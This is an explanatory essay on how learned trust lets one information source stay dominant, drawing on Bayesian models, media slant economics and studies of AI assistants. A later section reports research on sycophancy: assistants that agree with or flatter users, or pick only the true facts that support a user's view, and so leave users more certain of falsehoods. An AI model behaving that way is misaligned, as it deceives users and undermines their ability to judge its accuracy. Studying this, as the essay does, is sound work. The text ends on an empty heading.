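# How learned trust can entrench a dominant information source

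## What it means to trust a source, and when a source is entrenched

People learn most of what they know from others, including facts like the distance to the Moon or the vote count in an election. When several sources offer an answer, people have to decide which one to consult and how far to believe it, and their past experience with those sources is one of the main guides. Learned trust is the estimate of a source's accuracy that people form from this experience. Economists study it in the reputations of newspapers, psychologists in experiments on advice, and computer scientists in the use of AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Researchers in all three fields worry that learned trust can leave most of a population dependent on one source, even when a more accurate one is available.

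### Trust, reliance and the cycle that connects them

Learning whom to trust is a cycle in which a person consults a source, judges its report, revises her trust in the source, and chooses again whom to consult. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates this cycle. Each simulated user holds a belief about the quality of an AI system, acts on that belief, observes an outcome, and updates the belief. The user can solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer and check it.

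A commuter who checks a weather app every morning is consulting a source, which is anyone or anything a person uses for information, such as a neighbour, a newspaper, a search engine or an AI assistant. The app's accuracy is how often, or how closely, its reports match the truth. It might be right about rain on eight days in ten. Accuracy depends on the set of questions, so the same app may be good at forecasting tomorrow's weather and poor at forecasting next week's. The commuter's trust is her own estimate of the app's accuracy, which can be too high or too low. Reliance is acting on the app's report, for instance by leaving her umbrella at home because it showed sun, and she may do this even if she doubts the forecast. Feedback is evidence about the truth that reaches her after the report, whether or not she looked for it, such as getting wet at the bus stop. Verification is a deliberate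 check against evidence that doesn't depend on the app, such as looking out of the window at the western sky before she leaves.

Suppose most people in her town open this app before any other, making it the dominant source. The app is entrenched if it stays dominant even though a more accurate one is available. The entrenchment amounts to lock-in if nothing in the ordinary use of the app would ever lead people to switch.

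Many researchers define trust more broadly than this. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, defines it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. An advantage of the narrower definition is that an estimate of accuracy can be compared with actual accuracy. On either definition, people's reliance on a source often doesn't match their trust in it. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students about explanations from human experts and from AI. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but they avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent and turned to AI instead. One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," despite thinking AI was terrible at mathematics.

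A sample of eight students is too small to show how common the pattern is, but polling suggests that it is not rare. In a February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all, so at least a fifth had used it despite having little or no trust in it. Trust can still affect behaviour. About half of US adults never use a chatbot, and in Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026), 76% of these non-users gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a reason, including 45% who called it a major one.

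### Learning a source's accuracy from outcomes

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for how trust should respond to experience. Under this rule, a person revises beliefs in proportion to how well each possibility predicted the evidence. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

A listener meets a new source and has no idea of its accuracy p, the chance that any one answer is right. Her prior, which is what she believes before the reports come in, treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, and its average is one half. The source then answers ten questions, and she finds out each time whether the answer was right. Eight are right and two are wrong. If the true accuracy were p, the probability of that particular run of results would be p⁸(1 − p)². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight on each value of p by this quantity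 and rescales the weights so that they again add up to one. Values of p near 0.8 gain weight, and values near 0.2 lose almost all of theirs. The average of the new distribution is her revised trust:

(8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 9/12 = 0.75

In general, after k right answers out of n, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). It is as though she had seen one right and one wrong answer before she began, which puts her estimate a little below the observed 80%.

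The prior has less influence on her estimate as she sees more answers. After 80 right answers in 100 the estimate is 0.794, and after 800 in 1,000 it is 0.799. Her uncertainty also shrinks, with the standard deviation of her belief about p falling from 0.12 after ten answers to 0.04 after a hundred and about 0.013 after a thousand. By the law of large numbers, the observed share of right answers approaches the source's true accuracy, and so does her estimate.

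A strong prior only delays learning a source's true accuracy. A loyal reader's initial trust in a newspaper might have the weight of 90 right and 10 wrong reports, when the paper's true accuracy is 0.6. If 60 of the next 100 reports prove right, her estimate drops from 0.9 to 0.75; if 600 of the next 1,000 do, it drops to about 0.63. The exception is a reader who gives zero probability to the paper's true accuracy. She will never learn it, however many errors she sees, because multiplying zero by any evidence still gives zero.

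Few people do this arithmetic, and the rule is useful mainly as a benchmark. If a listener who reasons perfectly still ends up trusting the wrong source, better reasoning will not help her, and the problem must be in the evidence she receives. The convergence result depends on four assumptions about that evidence, none of which holds in ordinary life.

To learn how far to trust a source, a listener normally needs to see outcomes. A listener can check a weather forecast within hours, but a person who asks an AI assistant about the causes of a war, or which of two job offers to take, may never learn whether the answer was right. In Biswas's simulation, users discover the truth about an AI answer only when they verify it, and unchecked use gives them a noisier and too favourable impression. People do find substitutes for missing outcomes. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking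 and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) had 46 volunteers judge which of two briefly flashed boxes held more dots, hear a virtual adviser's opinion, and answer again. The experimenters measured trust by the volunteers' ratings of each adviser and by how far the advice moved their answers. Half of the volunteers heard a tone when their final answer was wrong and the other half got no feedback, yet both groups came to value the more accurate advisers. Those without feedback could judge an adviser by its agreement with their own more confident answers, but this method misleads when adviser and listener make the same mistakes.

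She must also keep consulting every source, since her estimate of a source improves only when she hears from it. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that one in five AI users uses more than one AI app. The others may have tried a rival or may use one in a browser, but on this evidence most users are not continually comparing apps.

Listeners must judge a source separately. If a thousand people each test it for themselves, their individual bad luck tends to cancel out. If 990 of them copy the other ten, all thousand opinions rest on ten tests, and bad luck is less likely to cancel out.

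Finally, the check must not depend on the source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, give the example of an assistant that cites an agency's official notice for a Friday application deadline. The user can proceed as though Friday were right, ask where the notice gives that date, or object that the notice gives Monday. Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort 368,644 real replies to checkable chatbot answers along these lines, and found that 28.7% visibly questioned the answer. This figure doesn't measure how often users verified answers, because it includes users who only asked the assistant whether it was sure, which sends the question back to the system that made the claim. It also misses users who checked elsewhere without saying so. Users rarely had a link to follow, since only 1.33% of the answers contained a written web address, although 31.9% appealed to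 research, experts or some other authority.

### Would a more accurate newcomer win?

A high share of users is weak evidence that a source is entrenched, since it may be dominant because it is the most accurate one available. A better test of entrenchment is whether a more accurate source, if one appeared and were open to anyone, would eventually displace the incumbent.

Under all four assumptions it would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the incumbent has given 750 right answers in 1,000, so listeners estimate its accuracy at 0.75. The newcomer's true accuracy is 0.85, but nobody knows this, and everyone's initial estimate is one half. A listener then asks both sources twenty questions. If the newcomer gets 17 right, which is typical, she raises her estimate of its accuracy to 18/22, or 0.82, and switches. About one in six listeners would be unlucky and still rank the newcomer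 lower after twenty answers, but after a hundred answers fewer than one in a hundred would. The incumbent is entrenched by definition, because it stays dominant for a while although something better exists, but listeners' ordinary experience gradually ends the entrenchment.

Dropping an assumption can change the result, even with the same two sources. If listeners consult only the source they currently rate highest, for instance, nobody consults the newcomer, and their estimate of it stays at one half. An observer who saw only the incumbent's market share and accuracy on the day before the newcomer arrived could not distinguish this town from the earlier one, where the incumbent holds its place by being accurate. Here, the incumbent may have earned its place through accuracy years ago, but it would now keep that place regardless of how accurate it is.

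The newcomer test concerns accuracy, so a market can fail it even when many users switch, if they switch for reasons unrelated to which source is right. ChatGPT's share of the global AI assistant market fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower figures in Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*. Many users are clearly able to leave, but it is much less clear that they left because of accuracy. In one week of March 2026, US users uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate after OpenAI agreed to work with the US Department of War. Google's rival assistant, Gemini, gained from its place in Android, as Sensor Tower's Seema Shah acknowledged in Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*, although it also grew quickly on iPhones, where it has no such advantage.

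Which source seems dominant depends on what one counts. Comscore put ChatGPT's share of prompts at 50% in June 2026, down from 70% in January (Digiday, *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*, 2026). Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). Neither firm measured dominance in the sense of which source people consult first or weigh most heavily.

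A source can keep its dominant position because people overestimate its accuracy, or because they estimate it correctly but care more about something else. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed belong largely to the second group, because they knew that the AI made mistakes and valued being able to ask it in private. Correcting their beliefs about accuracy would change little. Entrenchment comes from learned trust only when misjudging accuracy keeps people from a better source.

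### One company's assistant and assistants as a class

A person can depend on ChatGPT in particular, or on AI assistants in general without caring much which one she uses. Evidence for one kind of dependence is not evidence for the other, and recently the two have moved in opposite directions. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's share of users fell below half. Even with this growth in total use, half of US adults told Pew Research Center that they never use a chatbot.

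When the newcomer test is applied to a single assistant, the newcomer may be another company's assistant. When it is applied to assistants as a class, the newcomer has to be something other than an assistant. It might be a reference work, a specialist or a local newspaper that gets more of the relevant questions right. Even if assistants compete hard with one another, such an outsider may still be unable to win people back.

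Assistants make many of the same mistakes, which makes it harder for users to catch one assistant's errors by asking another. If such checks worked better, it would matter less which assistant people used. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 language models, the systems that assistants run on, to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across different companies, so better models may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across 568 questions.

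How much of this agreement is excessive is open to dispute, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that the answer can change drastically with the baseline. When a hard question has one tempting wrong answer, many models will choose it even if they have little else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to allow for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the remaining models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and counted only the agreement beyond what this would predict. They also used a file-compression program to measure how much structure each pair's writing had in common. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum), agreement averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. A second assistant therefore offers some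 check on the first, and a better one if the two models are dissimilar, but a source whose mistakes have different causes offers a stronger check.

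## Why sources slant reports toward what their audience already believes

After American troops fought a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in late 2003, Fox News reported that US forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The New York Times noted that Iraqis disputed the death toll, and Al Jazeera wrote that the only corpses at the city's hospital were those of civilians. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) explain how such slant could arise even if readers wanted only the truth and news companies wanted only profit. They argue that readers who can't check a source's accuracy judge it partly by whether its reports sound right, so a source that depends on their trust can look more accurate by telling them what they already expect.

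### Why an expected report looks more accurate

The model, set out in full in Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2005 working paper, has one newspaper and a question with two possible answers. Readers think one answer is likelier, and their prior θ is the probability they give it. The newspaper is either high-quality or normal. A high-quality newspaper always learns the truth and prints it. A normal one has evidence that points to the right answer with probability π, and it can print either answer. Only the newspaper knows its type. After the report, readers learn the truth with probability μ, which measures feedback. They then revise their estimate of the chance that the newspaper is high-quality, and its future profit rises with that estimate. The estimate represents trust, because readers expect more accuracy from a newspaper they think is likelier to be high-quality. The model also assumes that π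 is larger than θ, since readers would otherwise have no reason to act on a normal newspaper's evidence.

Suppose first that a normal newspaper prints whatever its evidence suggests, and that readers get no feedback. A high-quality newspaper prints the expected answer whenever it is true, which readers think happens with probability θ. A normal newspaper prints it when it is true and the evidence is right, or when it is false and the evidence is wrong:

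θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)

This is smaller than θ by (2θ − 1)(1 − π), which is positive whenever readers lean toward one answer and the normal newspaper makes some mistakes. When one answer is usually true, most mistakes are reports of the other one, so a newspaper that makes mistakes prints surprising answers too often. Readers who know this are right to raise their estimate after an expected report and lower it after a surprising one.

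Suppose θ is 0.7, π is 0.8, and readers initially think the newspaper is equally likely to be high-quality or normal. A high-quality newspaper would print the expected answer 70% of the time and a normal one 62% of the time. An expected report therefore raises the probability that the newspaper is high-quality from 0.5 to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.62), or 0.53, while a surprising report lowers it to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.38), or 0.44. These changes are modest, but they come from sound reasoning. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, an account of the research for general readers, gives the extreme case of a report that someone has spotted Elvis in Central Park, which would make readers think less of the newspaper even if they never checked the claim.

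People's opinions of real news outlets follow this pattern. In a 2002 survey, nearly 30% of American conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15% of liberals. The figures for National Public Radio were below 20% for conservatives and above 35% for liberals. Psychologists have often treated such results as evidence that people like to have their beliefs confirmed. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that readers who cared only about accuracy would give the same answers, so the survey can't separate the two explanations.

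### How far a newspaper will slant

If readers trust a newspaper more after expected reports, a normal newspaper gains by printing the expected answer even when its evidence supports the other one. But it can't do this every time, because then only high-quality newspapers would print surprising answers, and a surprising report would prove a newspaper's quality. In equilibrium, readers trust a newspaper equally whichever answer it prints, which requires a normal newspaper to print the expected answer exactly as often as a high-quality one.

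In the illustration, the normal newspaper has to print the expected answer 70% of the time instead of 62%. Its evidence points to the surprising answer 38% of the time, so it has to misreport 0.08/0.38 of those cases, or 21%. The general formula for this probability of misreporting is:

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

The numerator is the shortfall in expected reports, and the denominator is the chance that the evidence is surprising. Slant therefore grows as readers become surer of their prior, and it disappears as the normal newspaper's evidence becomes perfect. Without any feedback, more than one outcome is possible, including one in which a normal newspaper ignores its evidence entirely. The formula describes the most informative outcome, which is also the one the model approaches as feedback becomes very rare.

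If the readers' prior is correct, this slant reduces the normal newspaper's accuracy only slightly, from 80% to 78%. The loss is concentrated in cases where the unexpected answer is true, which the newspaper now reports correctly 63% of the time instead of 80%. If the prior is mistaken and the two answers are equally common, overall accuracy falls to 74%.

Slant also stops readers from learning which newspapers are good. Both types now print the expected answer 70% of the time, so whichever answer a newspaper prints, readers' estimate of its quality stays the same. Gentzkow and Shapiro don't model a newcomer challenging an established newspaper, but their result implies that a high-quality newcomer could be right every time and its reports would still give readers no reason to prefer it. An incumbent that began with more trust would keep its lead until readers got evidence from somewhere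 else.

The newspaper may not benefit from slanting its reports, because readers would value an honest report more and pay more for it. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that when readers think the newspaper is unlikely to be high-quality, a rule forcing it to report honestly would increase its profit and leave readers no worse off. The newspaper can't get the same result by promising honesty, because once readers believed the promise, it would gain by breaking it.

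### How much feedback makes slant unprofitable

Feedback weakens the incentive to slant because a false report exposes the newspaper as a normal one. If readers always learn the truth, the newspaper does best by printing whatever its evidence suggests. Slant disappears even before feedback is certain, at the level μ* where the expected gain from pleasing readers equals the expected loss from being caught.

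The same illustrative numbers show how the two sides compare, assuming that future profit rises in proportion to the readers' estimate. Suppose the newspaper shares its readers' prior and its evidence points to the surprising answer. If the truth stays hidden, printing the expected answer instead gains 0.53 − 0.44, or about 0.09. If the truth comes out, a correct report raises the readers' estimate to 0.56, and a false one reduces it to zero. Given its evidence, the newspaper thinks the surprising answer has a 63% chance of being true, so honesty is worth about 0.15 more than slant in this case. The two sides balance when

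(1 − μ) × 0.09 = μ × 0.15

which, before rounding, gives a μ* of 0.38. If readers learn the truth more often than that, the newspaper reports honestly. A newspaper that started out thinking both answers equally likely would have more confidence in its surprising evidence, and would report honestly once μ reached about 0.21.

The model therefore predicts little slant in weather forecasts and more in coverage of foreign wars or tax policy. Weather forecasts fit this prediction, since it rains about 20% of the time when they give a 20% chance of rain. But Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge that people may want accurate forecasts simply because they plan their days around the weather. They therefore turned to sport, where readers have strong feelings but most have little at stake. They compared the football predictions that New York Times sports editors made from 1994 to 2000 with the betting odds.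 The editors picked the Giants more often than the average team and the Jets less often, though both are New York teams. This counts against the idea that newspapers always flatter their readers. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a fan who wants an honest forecast of Sunday's game may still want election coverage that favors their side.

### Whether competition reduces slant

Competing newspapers can supply the missing feedback. Gentzkow and Shapiro extend the model so that one newspaper breaks a story, then its rivals learn the truth and publish their own reports. The rivals report honestly to protect their reputations. The more rivals there are, the more likely a reader is to see at least one of their reports, and with enough rivals slant disappears. CBS faced this kind of correction in 2004, when it reported on President George W. Bush's National Guard service using documents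 that may have been forged, and later had to apologise.

Independent ownership matters more than the number of outlets. In the model, if one company owns them all, a second outlet confirms the first outlet's report whether or not it is true, because contradicting it would damage the owner's reputation. Adding outlets then does not reduce slant. This result assumes that all the owner's outlets are equally good. If their quality can differ, the owner might accept some damage to one outlet's reputation to protect another's.

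Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, reach the opposite conclusion about competition, because they assume that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Readers in their model dislike reports that are far from their beliefs, but they also dislike heavy slant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data put economic growth at 2%, all readers believe it is 4%, and they dislike slant as much as they dislike being contradicted. A report of 3% will please them most. A second newspaper can't attract them by printing 2%, so it also prints 3% and competes on price. When readers disagree, competing newspapers slant in different directions to serve different groups, and each may slant more than a single newspaper would. Someone who reads them all can still form a balanced view, because the slants offset each other.

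The two models differ in what happens when a rival exposes a slanted report. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers lose trust in the newspaper because they were relying on it for the truth. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's, readers already know roughly how slanted a newspaper is when they buy it, so a rival has little to expose, and proof that the rival is more accurate would not win them over.

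Gentzkow and Shapiro tested their prediction with television coverage of the 2000 US presidential election. They measured how unequally 74 local stations in 58 markets divided speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore in the last 30 days of the campaign. They counted each station's imbalance separately, so a station favouring Bush could not cancel out one favouring Gore. Each additional news station in a market was associated with a drop in imbalance roughly equal to going from a 60–40 split to a 56–44 one. The pattern held after they adjusted for region, population and income, and it fits their model better than one in which competition makes stations' coverage diverge. However, equal time is a crude measure of accuracy, and the number of stations alone explained only about 8% of the variation between markets.

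Audiences with mixed beliefs complicate Gentzkow and Shapiro's result. Suppose half of the readers lean one way, half lean equally strongly the other way, and each reads only one of two newspapers. The newspapers may split the audience by belief and slant in opposite directions, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's account. Both may also report honestly and share the readers evenly, or one may report honestly and attract everyone while its rival slants. A newspaper with equal numbers of both kinds of reader gains nothing from slant, because any report that impresses half of its readers disappoints the other half.

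### When a false reputation fades

Undeserved trust in a newspaper should not last if readers keep receiving evidence about its accuracy. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove a general version of this in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. In their model, a long-lived player faces an audience that sees only noisy signs of its behaviour. The player can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it would not choose if the audience knew what it was really like. Once the audience trusts the reputation, the player gains by behaving worse than expected, and this gradually shows in the evidence.

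A false reputation fades only if the evidence looks different from what a deserved one would produce, and how fast it fades depends on that evidence. A newspaper that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of making no errors in ten reports and a 1% chance in twenty, so if readers could check every report, it would soon lose a reputation for never being wrong. If readers never learn the truth, Gentzkow and Shapiro's normal newspaper prints the answer readers expect exactly as often as a high-quality one, so a thousand more reports would not help readers tell them apart.

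### Whether people trust AI assistants that agree with them

AI assistants often agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their own views. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a theoretical paper, applies the same model to AI sycophancy and to competition between media companies, and describes Gentzkow and Shapiro's work as particularly close to its own. The comparison is limited because Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper slants its reports to seem accurate, while training on ratings would reward flattery even if users recognized it.

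In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeing version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also became surer that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues published a later version of the paper in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a sycophantic model again made people less willing to take responsibility and make amends.

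Participants described the agreeing assistant as objective and fair about as often as the critical one. This suggests that many of them took its agreement for an honest judgment, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers would. But the critical assistant was instructed to find fault, so the experiment can't show how people would have rated a neutral one.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary assistant, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, with three other versions of the same model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to be sycophantic, one more strongly than the other. All four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right on 82% of questions, the ordinary one on 60% and the most sycophantic one on 9%. Two hundred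 people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one. They also rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on trust, respect or satisfaction. One reason may be that the ordinary version was already very agreeable. It took the user's side on 72% to 80% of two-option opinion questions, where a neutral assistant would do so about half the time. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also suggests that people want only so much agreement. Participants viewed neutral or affirming responses more favorably than critical ones, but their ratings of quality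 fell when the validation became excessive, though the drop was sometimes smaller for relationship conflicts.

Together, the experiments suggest that disagreeing with people lowers their trust in an assistant more reliably than heavy flattery raises it. The reason is unclear. Naveed and Fain changed the assistant's tone along with its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its independence. Their participants also discussed matters of opinion and never saw the accuracy results, so the study tested what people trust when they get no feedback. In both studies, people rated a single assistant after a short conversation, and nobody had to choose between an accurate assistant and an agreeable one over months of use.

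### Why careful reasoning is not enough protection

Even a user who reasons perfectly can end up certain of something false after talking to a sycophantic assistant. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such a user, who begins undecided about, for instance, whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The assistant then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. When the assistant is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it honestly. When it is sycophantic, it makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. She treats every reply as impartial and updates her belief by Bayes'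 rule.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. With an impartial assistant, she almost never did. With an assistant whose every reply was sycophantic, she did about half the time, because the replies gave her no real evidence and only amplified whichever opinion she voiced early on. Making just one reply in ten sycophantic measurably raised the risk. Assistants that made random false claims misled her less often, so the harm came both from the claims being false and from their being matched to her opinion.

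Forbidding false claims helped but did not solve the problem, because the assistant could still choose which true fact to mention. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, similarly distinguish news outlets that distort facts from those that filter them. They think filtering plays a large part in media slant, but knew of no systematic evidence on how large. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also treats sycophancy as selecting which evidence the user sees. A Bayesian who sees only examples chosen to fit her current theory becomes more confident in it without getting any closer to the truth.

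Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who suspects sycophancy and learns how common it is as she learns about the question. This is closer to real learned trust, since her opinion of the assistant can fall. Her suspicion made her much less likely to become certain of something false. When most replies were sycophantic, she noticed that the assistant kept agreeing with her, discounted what it told her and stayed undecided. When 10% to 50% were sycophantic, she was still at greater risk than with an impartial assistant, because she learned something from the honest replies and couldn't tell which they were. An assistant restricted to true facts misled her more often than one that could invent them, probably because flattery is harder to detect when it uses selected truths. The simulated user hears only from the assistant, though, while a real person may have friends or newspapers whose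 evidence might keep her from being misled.

Private conversation may also remove a restraint that newspapers face. A newspaper prints the same report for all its readers, so in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model it has reason to report honestly when its audience is evenly divided. An assistant answers each user separately and can agree with both sides of an argument. Naveed and Fain gave their assistants 1,591 pairs of posts describing the same conflict from opposite sides, and in 25% of the pairs the ordinary version told both parties that they were not at fault. One can infer from the media models that a divided public would restrain an assistant less than a newspaper, but these experiments did not test that. Consulting a rival assistant may not correct the slant either, if the user tells both what she thinks before asking.

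## Judging accuracy by agreement when the truth is never seen

A listener who never finds out which answers were right can still compare a source's answers with her own. If she does better than chance, an accurate source will agree with her more often than an inaccurate one. This lets her recognise a source that is far more accurate than she is, but only if its mistakes are independent of hers.

Take questions with two possible answers, again with invented numbers. The listener is right 60% of the time and the source 90%. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

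0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

If she knows her own accuracy, she can calculate a source's accuracy from how often it agrees with her. A source that guessed at random would agree with her on 50% of questions and a perfect one on 60%, so each point of agreement above 50% corresponds to five points of accuracy above 50%. A source that agrees with her 58% of the time is therefore right 90% of the time.

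Any distortion in the agreement rate also grows fivefold in her estimate of the source's accuracy. A source that is right 70% of the time, and errs independently, would agree with her on 54 questions in a hundred, including 12 on which both are wrong. If a shared misconception makes both wrong on 14 questions, while the source's overall accuracy stays at 70%, both must also be right on two more questions. Agreement then rises to 58%, and she concludes that the source is right 90% of the time. Chance also typically shifts the agreement rate by about five points over a hundred questions, and her estimate by 25. These chance errors even out over thousands of questions, but the error from a shared misconception remains.

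### A yardstick with an unnoticed bias

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model a listener whose own reasoning leans slightly to one side without her knowing it. In each period she faces a new question whose answer is a number on a scale, such as how well masks stop a disease or how much fraud took place in an election. She forms a view from logic, memory and experience, and hears a source's report. She never learns the truth, but over many questions she learns how closely each source's reports track her own reasoning.

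The model measures accuracy as a correlation with the truth, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Her reasoning has accuracy a and a source has accuracy α. Bias is a correlation with the position that one political side, say conservatives, takes on each question. Her reasoning has bias b and the source has bias β. The conservative position is unrelated to the truth in the main case, so any pull towards it is pure error. In the long run, the correlation she observes between the source's reports and her own reasoning is

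aα + bβ

The listener knows a but is certain that b is zero. She therefore puts the whole correlation down to the source's accuracy, and divides by a to recover it:

trust = α + bβ/a

Suppose her own reasoning has an accuracy a of 0.2 and a bias b of 0.15. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.7 has a correlation of 0.14 with her reasoning, so she trusts it at 0.70, its true accuracy. A slanted source with an accuracy of 0.4 and a bias of 0.6 has a correlation of 0.08 + 0.09, or 0.17. She trusts it at 0.85, more than twice its true accuracy, and prefers it to the neutral one. Her trust is the correlation divided by a, so when a is only 0.2, a difference of 0.03 in correlation becomes a difference of 0.15 in trust. If a were 0.6, the same bias would lead her to trust the slanted source at only 0.55, and she would correctly prefer the neutral one, which she would still trust at 0.70.

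This listener wants only the truth and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. More experience doesn't help her either, because the formula already describes her trust after unlimited experience. The formula holds as long as b ≤ a and |α| + |β| ≤ 1. Otherwise, she might see correlations that her view of the world rules out.

The result depends mainly on the listener's certainty that she is unbiased. Gentzkow and colleagues defend this assumption with psychological research in which people overlook or underestimate their own biases. Someone who went to good public schools, for instance, may find the benefits of teachers' unions easier to call to mind than the costs, without noticing any political lean. They also show that the result holds if she believes she has some small, fixed bias. A listener who seriously doubted her own impartiality would be harder to mislead, though she would also learn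 less from the comparison.

A reader can't judge how accurate sources are without trusting something in advance. If she has only the sources' reports, any one of them could be perfectly accurate, unrelated to the truth or the exact reverse of it, and the reports would look the same. Two newspapers that always agree may both be right or both be wrong. If she starts out thinking each source is as likely to mislead as to inform, nothing she reads will change her best guess about any question. The thing she trusts in advance could be her own reasoning, a parent, the Bible or a particular news outlet, and its bias carries over into her trust in everything else.

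### Overconfidence and wider reading

So far the listener has known how weak her own reasoning is. Gentzkow and colleagues also consider a listener who doesn't know this but does know which position each political side takes. She can become overconfident but never underconfident. Her reasoning correlates with her side's positions and with the reports of good sources, and together these correlations can be stronger than weak, unbiased reasoning could produce. Because she assumes her reasoning is unbiased, she concludes that it must be more accurate than she thought.

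With the earlier numbers, she can end up trusting a slanted source more than a perfect one. Suppose one source is perfect, with an accuracy of 1 and no bias, and another is slanted, with an accuracy of 0.8 and a bias of 0.6. The lowest value of her own accuracy that fits what she sees is √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25. Suppose also that she rules out any higher value. The perfect source has a correlation of 0.20 with her reasoning, so she trusts it at 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. The slanted source has a correlation of 0.25, so she trusts it completely. By the model's formula for perceived bias, she also thinks the slanted source is neutral and the perfect one has a bias of 0.6 against her side.

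In the model, reading more widely can help a listener, make no difference or do harm, because she judges every additional source by the same standard. If she sees several sources, she can weight them to suit her own reasoning, even if no single source suits it. For example, suppose a market has one neutral source and two that slant in opposite directions, all free of random error. If listeners' bias is small relative to the slants, those who must pick one source all pick the neutral one and hold the same beliefs. Those who see all three add a little of the slant they find convincing and end up disagreeing. With a somewhat larger bias, listeners who pick one source choose a partisan one that is more slanted than their ideal, so seeing all three moderates their views.

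### One dominant source or several rivals

Gentzkow and colleagues study political division, so they give their listeners opposing biases. In the example, a listener with a bias of −0.15 trusts the slanted source at 0.4 − 0.45, or −0.05, so she thinks it slightly worse than useless. She would trust a source with the opposite slant at 0.85. A population divided equally between the two kinds of listener would therefore support two rival sources, and each half would trust its own source more than the neutral one, although the neutral one is more accurate than either.

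If everyone's reasoning leans the same way, however, the same formula implies that every listener trusts the same slanted source at 0.85 and the neutral one at 0.70. The slanted source then becomes dominant and stays dominant, even though its accuracy is only 0.4. This is lock-in, since further experience only confirms the ranking. An unbiased newcomer would still win if its accuracy were above 0.85, which is more than twice the incumbent's.

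People can also share a bias for non-political reasons, such as experience that shows them all the same side of a question. For example, parents who watch teachers at work may see more evidence for teachers' unions than against them. The bias could also come from the dominant source itself, if people got their sense of what is plausible from it. Consensus about a source is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy when the people who agree have all judged it by similar standards. When people visibly disagree, an outsider can at least infer that some of them must be wrong.

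### How people judge advisers without feedback

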